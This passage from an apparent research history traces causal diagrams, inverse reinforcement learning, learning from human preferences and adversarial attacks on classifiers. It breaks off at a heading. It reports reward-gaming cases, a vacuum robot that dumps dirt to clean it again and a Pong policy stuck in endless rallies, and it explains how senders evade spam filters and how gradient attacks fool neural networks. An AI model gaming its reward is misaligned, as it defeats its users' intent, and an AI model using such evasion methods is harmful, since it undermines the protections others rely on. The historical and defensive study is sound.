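Ronald Howard, who had set out policy iteration in 1960, later worked with decision analysts at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a non-profit contractor in California. Howard, James Matheson and three colleagues recall in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2006) that influence diagrams were first used in 1973. The analysts wanted to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and measure the value of information the Defense Intelligence Agency collected.

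The usual tool was a decision tree, which has a branch for every combination of events, but the Gulf had too many combinations. Even ten yes-or-no events require 1,023 probabilities. An influence diagram shows each event once, with an arrow from one event to another if the second's probability depends on the first. If each of the ten events depends only on the one before it, 19 probabilities are enough.

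The diagram also includes decisions. An arrow from an event to a decision means the decision maker will know about the event when choosing. To value a piece of intelligence, an analyst compares the best expected result with and without that arrow. Researchers later used similar diagrams to study the incentives of AI agents.

In *Software Development for Decision Analysis*, Miller (1974) reported to DARPA on a $155,000 contract and listed an internal memo called "Coalescence and Influence Diagrams". Miller, Howard, Matheson and two others gave a fuller account in a 1976 report, which *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* lists under the same contract number. DARPA therefore paid for developing the method. The Gulf study came before the contract, so its funding probably came from elsewhere.

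### Potential outcomes

Statisticians were meanwhile developing a language without arrows. Donald Rubin, then at the Educational Testing Service, a private non-profit organisation, published *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974). In Rubin's framework, each person has two potential outcomes, one with a treatment and one without it, and the effect of the treatment on that person is the difference:

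effect on person i = Y_i(treated) − Y_i(untreated)

Nobody can observe both of a person's potential outcomes, with the treatment and without it. Gelman (2017), in *Donald Rubin*, writes that this is commonly called the fundamental problem of causal inference. A randomised experiment can still estimate the average effect, because chance makes the treated and untreated groups alike apart from the treatment. Neyman had used potential outcomes for experiments in 1923, and Rubin extended the idea to studies without randomisation. In such studies, a researcher has to assume that treatment is unrelated to potential outcomes among people with the same recorded characteristics. Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum later called a version of this condition strong ignorability.

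### From Bayesian networks to the do-operator

In the 1980s Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Bayesian networks to help computers reason under uncertainty. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and arrows without loops. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it, and the probability of any combination of values is

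P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

An influence diagram without decisions looks much like a Bayesian network, but the two are less closely connected than this suggests. In his retrospective *Influence Diagrams*, Pearl argues that influence diagrams had only a mild influence on research into automated reasoning because they originally lacked a formal basis for features such as efficient calculation. Pearl had an interest in this account because he developed Bayesian networks, the rival method.

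The arrows in a Bayesian network need not represent causes. A network with an arrow from a barometer to the weather can predict rain well, but moving the needle by hand won't change the weather. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, made the arrows causal by treating each variable as the output of a mechanism:

x_i = f_i(parents of x_i, ε_i)

where ε_i stands for random influences outside the diagram. Wright's equations have this form, but Pearl left the function f_i unspecified, so the effects no longer had to be proportional to their causes. To represent an intervention on X, one deletes the equation for X, puts the chosen value x in its place and leaves every other equation alone.

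The economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold had proposed deleting equations in 1960, and Pearl credited a 1993 book by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines with the first graphical account of such manipulations. Pearl contributed a notation and rules for calculating with it. He wrote set(X = x) in the 1995 paper and later changed it to do(X = x). P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happened to be x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone sets X to x.

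### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose that a hospital has treated 800 patients, half of them with a mild form of a disease and half with a severe form.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Severe | 150 of 300 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All | 240 of 400 (60%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |

The drug looks harmful overall, although patients in both groups did better with it. Doctors mostly gave it to severely ill patients, who were less likely to recover anyway. Severity is a confounder because it affects both who gets the drug and who recovers.

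If Z is severity, X the drug and Y recovery, the network formula is

P(x, y, z) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z)

If the hospital gave everyone the drug, severity would no longer affect who got it, so the factor P(x | z) drops out. Adding up the rest over both levels of severity gives the back-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

The adjusted recovery rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% with the drug and 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% without it. The drug therefore raises recovery by 10 points, whereas in the raw comparison recovery was 10 points lower with the drug. The raw figure for treated patients gives severe cases a weight of 75%, their share of that group, although they make up only 50% of all patients.

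Pearl's back-door criterion specifies which variables to adjust for. None of them may be an effect of X, and together they must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. In this example, the only such path runs through severity.

### Direct and indirect effects

Now suppose that the same 800 records came from a randomised trial, and that the rows show blood pressure a week after treatment, normal in the first row and high in the second. Suppose also that nothing else affects both blood pressure and recovery. Blood pressure is then a mediator, meaning that part of the drug's effect passes through it. The total effect is the difference in the bottom row, −10 points, and adjusting for blood pressure would give the wrong answer. As with Wright's guinea pigs, the conclusion drawn from the same numbers is different because an arrow has changed direction.

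Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, studied how to separate the part of an effect that passes through a mediator from the part that does not. They defined the pure direct effect as the change in the outcome when the treatment changes but the mediator keeps the value it would have had without treatment. Pearl renamed this the natural direct effect in 2001, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). The natural indirect effect is the change in the outcome when no treatment is given but the mediator takes the value it would have had with treatment.

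In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, the 2001 paper, Pearl gave formulas for both. If x means the drug and x* no drug, then in a simple case like this one

direct effect = Σ [P(y | x, z) − P(y | x*, z)] P(z | x*)
indirect effect = Σ P(y | x*, z) [P(z | x) − P(z | x*)]

Without the drug, 75% of patients have normal blood pressure, and with it only 25% do. The direct effect is 0.75 × (90 − 80) + 0.25 × (50 − 40) = 10 points. The indirect effect is 80 × (0.25 − 0.75) + 40 × (0.75 − 0.25) = −20 points. The drug helps directly but does more harm by raising blood pressure, so it would be a useful medicine if its manufacturer could remove this side effect.

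Here the two effects add up to the total of −10, but they don't always. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. Suppose aspirin alone does nothing. The direct and indirect effects are then both zero, because neither treatment nor aspirin works without the other, yet the total effect is positive because the treated patient also takes aspirin. The controlled direct effect, which fixes the mediator at a chosen level, is zero without aspirin but positive with it.

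Robins and Greenland showed that randomising the treatment is not enough to separate direct from indirect effects. To measure the direct effect in one patient, researchers would have to observe the mediator without treatment, then treat the same patient while holding the mediator at that value. Pearl's formulas avoid this by assuming that a patient's outcome at fixed levels of treatment and mediator is independent of the mediator's value under a different treatment. No experiment can check this assumption, because no patient can be both treated and untreated at once. Naimi (2014) reviews such "cross-world" assumptions among the reasons natural effects are hard to interpret. The difficulty is much smaller for a neural network, because researchers can run it twice and copy activity from one run to the other, a technique called activation patching.

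### Can data supply the diagram?

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines developed algorithms that use patterns of independence in data to search for causal diagrams. If A causes B and B causes C, A and C are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of B. Two separate causes of one effect can be unrelated overall but correlated among cases where the effect occurs. For example, dead batteries and broken bulbs are unrelated faults, but if a torch has failed and its battery is good, the bulb is probably broken.

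A typical algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent, either in all the data or among cases with the same values of some other variables. It then looks for the pattern of dependence that shows two arrows point to the same variable. The directions of some arrows often remain undecided. The diagrams A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply the same independence, so no amount of observational data can distinguish them.

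In *Discussion of paper by J. Pearl* (1995), Stephen Fienberg, Glymour and Spirtes set out two axioms behind this work. The causal Markov axiom is that each variable is independent of everything except its effects once its direct causes are known. Faithfulness is the assumption that the data contain no other independences. It fails if, for example, a drug's benefit and its side effect cancel exactly, and the algorithm then indicates that the drug does nothing. Exact cancellation is very unlikely, but near cancellation can look the same in a small sample.

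### The dispute between the schools

The journal Biometrika published Pearl's 1995 paper with comments from other researchers. Several objected that its conclusions depend on an assumed diagram. David Freedman praised the clarity of Pearl's language but wrote that "validation of causal models remains an unresolved problem". Pearl had conceded in the paper that observational studies usually cannot test the assumptions in the diagram.

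Paul Rosenbaum illustrated the danger with a trial of clofibrate, a drug that lowers blood fats. Among patients assigned to clofibrate, 15% of those who took it reliably died within five years, compared with 25% of those who did not. A diagram with arrows from assignment to the amount taken, and from the amount taken to survival, would imply that the drug saved lives. But in the placebo group the figures were 15% and 28%, and total mortality was similar in the two groups. Pearl answered that Rosenbaum's diagram was wrong because it left out whatever made patients both take their pills and live longer, and that the data contradicted it. Pearl was right, but no one could have detected the mistake from the figures for clofibrate patients alone.

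Imbens and Rubin complained instead that graphs hide assumptions and give researchers false confidence. Pearl had shown how to use measurements of tar in the lungs to calculate the effect of smoking on lung cancer, even if an unobserved gene influences both. He mentioned one condition, that smoking causes cancer only through tar. Imbens and Rubin pointed out that smokers might also live in cities and breathe in more tar from pollution. Pearl replied that the diagram rules this out openly, because it has no link for a common cause of smoking and tar. But a visible assumption can still be false, and Cox and Wermuth thought situations where anyone could make such assumptions confidently were likely to be rare.

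The disagreement was mostly about which language helps researchers avoid mistakes. Pearl gave rules for translating a diagram into statements about potential outcomes, and James Robins had derived the same basic formula from potential outcomes. Some assumptions, such as that no patient would take a treatment only when told not to, are easier to state in Rubin's terms. But Fienberg, Glymour and Spirtes reported that even experts have difficulty judging which independences follow from a set of assumptions, as they must when using potential outcomes. Pearl later complained that leading statisticians had rejected graphs as "non-scientific ad-hockery", citing a 2009 article by Rubin.

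### What the payers wanted

Acknowledgements, contract records and index terms identify public payers for much of this work.

| Work | Payer on record |
|---|---|
| Influence diagrams, 1974–1976 | DARPA |
| Robins and Greenland on direct effects, 1992 | US Public Health Service |
| Pearl on causal diagrams, 1995 | Air Force Office of Scientific Research, NSF |
| Pearl on direct and indirect effects, 2001 | NSF, Office of Naval Research, Air Force Office of Scientific Research |
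| Pearl's survey of the field, 2009 | Office of Naval Research |

The last entry comes from Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*.

DARPA's aims were practical. According to Miller, they were to classify decision problems as a basis for "integrated computer aids for decision making" and to transfer SRI's decision-tree program to two computers, one of them available for classified work. *Advanced Decision Technology Program* (1977), a review of the wider programme, describes research on "utilitarian decision aids" and their application to Defense Department problems. The Navy's interest was similar. Merkhofer, Miller and Robinson wrote *Decision Structuring Aid* (1977) for the Office of Naval Research under its Operational Decision Aids project. Pearl's acknowledgements list sponsors but not their purposes, so they don't show what the agencies hoped to get from causal inference.

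DARPA could see results quickly. By 1976 SRI had a working method, and the analysts had found that the diagrams, which they had invented for another purpose, also helped them communicate with experts and policy makers. Pearl's sponsors waited longer. In 1995 Pearl admitted that the theory of causal inference had so far had only a minor impact on ordinary researchers, statistics textbooks and public policy. By 2009 a reviewer could have defended the grants by their promise for medicine and social science, where experiments are often impossible. The methods would have seemed unlikely to be needed for neural networks, where an experimenter can change any unit at will.

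## 1998–2017: Learning a reward from people

Dynamic programming and reinforcement learning both need someone to supply the reward, and people often supply the wrong one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner earns a reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. From 1998, researchers looked for ways to learn the reward from people instead, first from what people do and later from their judgments of what a machine does.

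### Many rewards for one behaviour

Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. The method looks for a reward that would make a person's behaviour the best policy. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave three algorithms for the problem and identified its main difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

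The machine that is either in good order or worn makes a small example. Suppose the owner always repairs it when it is worn, repairs cost nothing, and the reward depends only on the machine's state. Let g be the reward for a day in good order and w the reward for a day worn. Under this policy

V(good) = g + γ[½ V(good) + ½ V(worn)]
V(worn) = w + γV(good)

and subtracting one equation from the other gives

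V(good) − V(worn) = (g − w) / (1 + γ/2)

Repairing is optimal whenever g, the reward for a good machine, is at least as large as w, the reward for a worn one. Rewards of 12 and 3 therefore explain the owner's behaviour, but so do 1 and 0, or −5 and −100. Even 0 and 0 explain it, because every policy is then equally good.

The ambiguity matters when circumstances change. Suppose the price of a repair rises to 5 and the discount factor is 0.8. If the rewards are 12 and 3, the owner should keep repairing the machine. If they are 1 and 0, a good machine is worth only about 1.7 more than a worn one to an owner who never repairs, so the owner should leave it worn. A robot that had inferred the wrong rewards would have copied the owner perfectly before the price rose, but would now make the wrong choice.

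Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this method gives 1 and 0 for the machine. It rules out the solution in which every outcome has the same reward, but the owner's behaviour is no better evidence for 1 and 0 than for 0.6 and 0.5.

### Copying a driver

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can do about as well as an expert without finding the expert's true reward. Their main example was driving on a highway. Drivers trade off speed, distance from other cars and choice of lane, but they can't say how much weight they give to each. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

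R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) lists the features of state s, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit another car, and w lists their weights. If μ(π) is the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π, the value of the policy is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature totals are therefore equally good, whatever the weights. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1 and the distance between two policies' totals is at most ε, their values differ by at most ε.

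The algorithm searches for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and repeats both steps until the margin is small.

One of the two researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm imitated them all. In the "nasty" style, the aim was to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm gave collisions a reward weight of −0.08 after a careful demonstration and +0.23 after the nasty one. The method thus copies a driver's aims, good or bad, so its safety depends on the demonstrator.

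### Maximum entropy

Matching features is ambiguous too, because many mixtures of policies can produce the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this by choosing the probability distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that matches the expert's features but shows no other preference between paths. When every action has a certain result, the probability of a path ζ is

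P(ζ) = e^(θ · f(ζ)) / Z

where f(ζ) is the total of each feature along the path, θ is the list of weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent is the path's total reward. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. With only two paths, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

To fit the weights, a computer raises a feature's weight when real paths contain more of that feature than the model predicts, and lowers it when they contain less. The model gives poor paths some probability, so the method can cope with demonstrators who make mistakes.

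Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who had covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The model learned how much the drivers disliked various roads and turns, and then predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips. On average, its most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance of the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. The gain over the best rival method based on inverse reinforcement learning, which reached 77.7%, was small. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called a later version the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

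### Scores and comparisons

It is usually easier to judge how well a task was done than to demonstrate it, but inverse reinforcement learning needs somebody who can demonstrate the task. This is difficult if the robot has many joints and a body unlike a person's. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that such methods struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine.

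In *TAMER* (2008), Knox and Stone had a person watch a program and give numerical rewards for its actions. The program learned to predict these rewards and took whichever action had the highest prediction. It did not need to add up future rewards, because a trainer who approves of a move has already considered where it will lead. In Tetris, the program cleared an average of more than 50 lines by its third game, learning about ten times faster than the best programs that taught themselves. Knox and Stone stressed in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) that a trainer needs to know the task but not how to program.

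People use scoring scales inconsistently, a problem that had troubled food researchers in the 1950s. In 2009 Yisong Yue, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues at Cornell University studied how to learn from comparisons alone, which they called the duelling bandits problem. The main application was search engines. An engine can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page and record which method's links get more clicks. The learner picks two options at a time, receives only the result of the comparison, and tries to find the best option without showing too many bad ones. The loss in each round is based on how far the best option's chance of beating each of the two exceeds 50%. If those chances are 60% and 70%, the loss is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The theory covered single choices, not long series of actions.

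Preference-based reinforcement learning extended comparisons to behaviour over time. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups introduced it independently in 2011. In France, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag asked an expert to compare whole runs of a robot, learned a score from the answers and used it to choose the next run to show. In Germany, Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues compared the actions available in a given state. Fürnkranz and Christian Wirth were surveying the new field by 2013. Eyke Hüllermeier belonged to the German group and co-wrote the Kaufmann survey, so its account of the origins comes partly from a participant.

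### A game with a hidden goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who worked with Russell at Berkeley, saw two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to make robots helpful. A robot that watched someone make coffee every morning might learn to seek coffee for itself. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is also a poor teacher, because they don't show the robot things like where the spare coffee is.

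In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward. The reward depends on a number or list of numbers, θ, that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act. Both get more reward if the robot understands the goal, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn without being told to.

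In one example from the paper, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely, and the true value is 0.52.

| Person makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
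| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.80 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person will make two paperclips, as someone working alone would. But the robot would take two paperclips as a sign of a strong preference for them, so the person does better by giving up 0.04 at the start to show that the preference is weak.

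Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies is equivalent to a planning problem for a single decision maker who can't observe θ. That problem still took too much computation to solve except in small cases. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially by using the fact that the person knows everything relevant. In the larger problems this made solvable, the person's best policy included teaching.

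### Three processes in a loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied comparisons to systems built from large neural networks. Three of the six worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company. In their method, three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
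2. A person watches pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. The reward model adjusts its parameters to fit all the answers so far.

The reward model predicts a reward for every step, and a clip's score, S, is the sum of these predictions. The probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

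P(1 beats 2) = e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂)

which is the Bradley–Terry model with clips in place of foods. The loss is −log P for the choice the person actually made, added up over all the comparisons. If the clips score 3 and 2, the loss is 0.31 when the person chooses clip 1 and 1.31 when the person chooses clip 2.

According to the formula, people almost never choose a much worse clip, but in practice they sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. If two clips' scores differ by 10, a single slip then adds 3 to the loss instead of 10.

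The team also trained several reward models on different samples of the answers, and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. The aim was to save effort, but on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

On eight simulated robotics tasks, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward after 700 comparisons. With 1,400 comparisons made by a program using the true reward, it did slightly better than training on the true reward directly. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward, much as reward shaping does.

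The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the system learned a good deal on most of the games, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, it beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's own score. An untrained algorithm rarely passes another car by chance, so the score gave it little to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress towards passing one.

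The best-known result is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. People can easily recognise a backflip, even though it is hard to see how anyone would write a reward for one. The researchers judged the backflips themselves, although the paper describes its feedback as coming from non-experts and contractors did supply most of it. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run.

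Christiano and colleagues found that when the reward model learned only from clips collected at the start of training, the system sometimes learned in Pong to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. The policy had begun to behave in ways that the early human judgements didn't cover. The researchers concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the policy is learning.

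### How the earlier work reached the 2017 paper

| Earlier work | Connection with the 2017 method | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | Same formula, cited | Direct reuse |
| Policy gradient methods | Algorithms that trained the policy, cited | Direct reuse |
| Preference-based reinforcement learning | Same basic approach as Akrour's group, cited | Direct reuse of the procedure |
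| Apprenticeship learning | Pieter Abbeel co-wrote both the 2004 paper and the algorithm used for the robots | Transmission through people |
| TAMER | Also learns a reward from feedback, cited as less similar | Resemblance |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | The method fits its framework, cited | Resemblance |
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Formula of the same form, not cited | Resemblance |
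| Duelling bandits | Also learns from comparisons, not cited | Resemblance |

The European link is stronger than the usual histories of chatbots suggest. Christiano and colleagues say that they followed Akrour's basic approach, and that their method of asking for comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli of Oregon State University. But they changed a good deal. Akrour's group had worked on problems with at most four degrees of freedom or a small number of states, with features written by hand. Wilson's group had tested its method on simulated answers.

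Inverse reinforcement learning's influence on the 2017 paper is harder to judge. The paper cites Ng and Russell's approach, but as an alternative that fails when people can't demonstrate a task. Its formula for clips has the same form as Ziebart's formula for paths, yet it credits Bradley, Terry and Luce. The two fields are connected more clearly through people than through equations. Abbeel learned inverse reinforcement learning from Ng at Stanford, then moved to Berkeley, where he helped develop cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and trust region policy optimization, the algorithm that trained the 2017 paper's simulated robots. Shane Legg and Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper, had done doctorates on the theory of reinforcement learning under Marcus Hutter, Legg in Switzerland and Leike in Australia.

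### Public grants, charities and laboratories

| Work | Payers named in the acknowledgements |
|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, 2004 | Department of the Interior/DARPA |
| Ziebart and colleagues, 2008 | None |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | DARPA, NSF fellowship, Future of Life Institute, Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind |

The 2016 paper is the first in this lineage to mention AI-safety philanthropy. Its acknowledgement lists DARPA and NSF alongside the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, largely with philanthropic money.

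Grants are only part of the public contribution. Knox and Stone worked at the University of Texas, a public university. Sebag and Schoenauer worked for French national research bodies and Fürnkranz for a German public university. In 2017, OpenAI was still a non-profit that depended on donors.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari experiment using the 2017 method cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, which many university groups could have afforded. These figures exclude salaries and failed experiments, though, and the two laboratories also had unusual experience of training neural networks by reinforcement learning.

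### What a funder could have known by 2017

In 2004 DARPA had good reason to like apprenticeship learning, because the agency wanted self-driving vehicles and the method could learn a driving style in two minutes. In 2012 a grant reviewer would have found preference-based reinforcement learning harder to judge. The idea was sensible, and two groups had arrived at it separately, so no single grant was likely to be essential. But the test problems were tiny, and nothing showed that the method would work on large ones. Making it work on large problems depended on neural networks that could learn to play Atari games, which DeepMind first described in 2013.

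By the end of 2017, a funder could see that a few hours of human judgment could train a fairly complex system, though the evidence still came from games and simulated robots. It had taken foresight to see how the pole balancer or the taste tests were relevant to alignment. The relevance was now clear, because the 2016 and 2017 papers both begin with the danger that a machine will pursue an objective its users did not intend.

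## 2004–2019: Classifiers that face an adversary

Learning from human preferences assumes that the people who supply the data want the system to succeed, but spammers want a spam filter to fail. A spam filter is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to a category. Most classifiers learn from past examples on the assumption that future ones will be similar, and spammers broke this assumption by rewriting their messages. Research on spam, and a separate discovery about images, drew attention to this weakness, which neural networks share with simple filters.

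### A filter that expects to be fooled

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a sender. The filter gives each word a score based on how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks any message whose scores add up to more than a threshold. The sender can change the message, but every change lowers the sender's utility. In the main experiment, each added word subtracted 1 from that utility, and getting a message through added 20.

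The sender's best plan is to add the fewest harmless words that bring the total below the threshold, and to give up if that takes more than 20. For a message 6 points over, four words are enough if each takes off 1.5 points, but if each takes off only 0.25, the sender would need 24 and should leave the message alone.

Dalvi and colleagues then designed a filter that expects this plan. When a message x′ arrives, the filter works out which spam messages the sender would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

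P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam)

where the sum covers every original message x that the sender would send as x′. An innocent-looking message is therefore suspicious if it is a cheap disguise for a common kind of spam.

The test data came from a linguistics mailing list and included 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of them. When the sender added words, the ordinary filter missed all 481 and the new filter missed 93. When the sender could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

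These results overstate the new filter's performance, because it faced exactly the sender it was designed for and each side knew the other's costs. Over several rounds, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. Words the sender had used to disguise spam began to look suspicious, so the sender dropped them, and they soon looked innocent again.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that the sender knows how the filter works. They asked what a sender could achieve just by submitting messages and seeing which ones got through. For filters that add up scores for the presence or absence of words, they proved that a sender can find a way to get a message through with at most twice the minimum number of word changes. The number of trials this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even though no known fast method can always tell whether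 a particular word matters to the filter.

Lowd and Meek tested the idea on spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. More than half of the altered messages they found needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and none needed more than 50% extra. But some searches failed at the start, and the typical search took thousands of test messages, which means an email provider that watched for repeated tests could have made the attack much harder.

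### From spam to images

Some researchers hoped that more complicated classifiers would be safer. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) quote a 2013 study of software that detects malicious PDF files. The strongest attack the researchers in that study could think of got only 0.025% of malicious files past a non-linear classifier, which does more than add up scores. Biggio and Roli point out that the attack was suited to linear classifiers and too simple for this one.

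Later in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to attack non-linear classifiers, including small neural networks (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*). Training calculates how the loss changes with the parameters, but an attacker can hold the parameters fixed and calculate how the classifier's output changes with the input. The team's attacks succeeded with high probability even when the attacker had only a substitute classifier trained on 100 files.

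Neural networks at first seemed to resist the attack. Their output was almost flat for many malicious files, so the gradient didn't show the attacker how to change them. When Biggio and colleagues also steered the search towards files that resembled legitimate ones, the attack evaded the networks too.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues wanted to understand what image-recognition networks had learned, not to study security. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected to see the object or its background change noticeably. But people could hardly see the changes the team found. The team called the altered images adversarial examples.

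Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial changes to handwritten digits, with a typical size of about 0.06 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, made a network misread every digit. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable to people, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Some adversarial examples also misled other networks, including ones trained on a separate set of images.

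The result surprised researchers who had assumed that a network that does well on new images must also treat nearly identical images alike. The paper's 13 references include none of the work on spam. Readers of that work would have expected a determined attacker to beat a neural network, though probably not with invisible changes. Biggio and Roli complain that image researchers later rediscovered other known ideas, such as attacking through a substitute classifier. Their own earlier work gives them a stake in this claim, but the dates support it.

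### Training against the worst case

One defense against adversarial examples is to train the network on them. Dalvi and colleagues had already adapted their filter to simulated attacks, and Szegedy and colleagues mixed altered digits into their training data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy made the examples much faster to produce by using a single gradient step. But when the permitted changes are large, a network trained on these examples can learn to resist one-step attacks and still fail against attacks that take several steps.

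Mądry and colleagues stated the general problem in 2017. Let x be an input, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and S the set of changes an attacker may make. Adversarial training looks for

min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

where E is the average over examples. The inner maximum is the attack with the greatest loss, and the outer minimum is the training. As with Danskin's missile defences, one side commits itself first and the other responds to what it sees.

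A linear classifier with two inputs shows how one step of training works. Suppose the correct label is positive and the classifier's total is m = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with loss

L = log(1 + e^−m)

The weights are 1 and 2 and the inputs are 1 and 0.3, so m = 1.6. The attacker may change each input by up to 0.4. Both weights are positive, so the worst attack lowers the inputs to 0.6 and −0.1, and m falls to 0.4. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 adds 1/(1 + e^m) times each input to that input's weight.

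| | Inputs used for the step | Weights afterwards | Loss under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 1 and 2 | 0.513 |
| Ordinary step | 1 and 0.3 | 1.168 and 2.050 | 0.476 |
| Adversarial step | 0.6 and −0.1 | 1.241 and 1.960 | 0.456 |

The ordinary step gives more weight to both inputs, but the adversarial step gives less weight to the second because the attacker can reverse its sign.

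Danskin's theorem justifies treating the attack as fixed when calculating the step, because the loss is smooth and there is a single worst attack. If a weight were zero, every change to its input would tie for worst, and the theorem's simple formula would not apply.

In a linear classifier, the worst attack always lowers m by 0.4 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Biggio and Roli credit Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor with showing in 2009 that, for one common type of linear classifier, preparing for the worst attack is equivalent to penalising large weights. Statisticians already penalised large weights for other reasons.

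A neural network has no such formula for its worst attack. Many networks also use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the loss has corners. Mądry and colleagues therefore searched for attacks by taking repeated gradient steps. They started from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. This was good evidence that attackers who use gradients would not do much better, but it could not rule out a rare attack with a much higher loss.

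### The results on CIFAR-10

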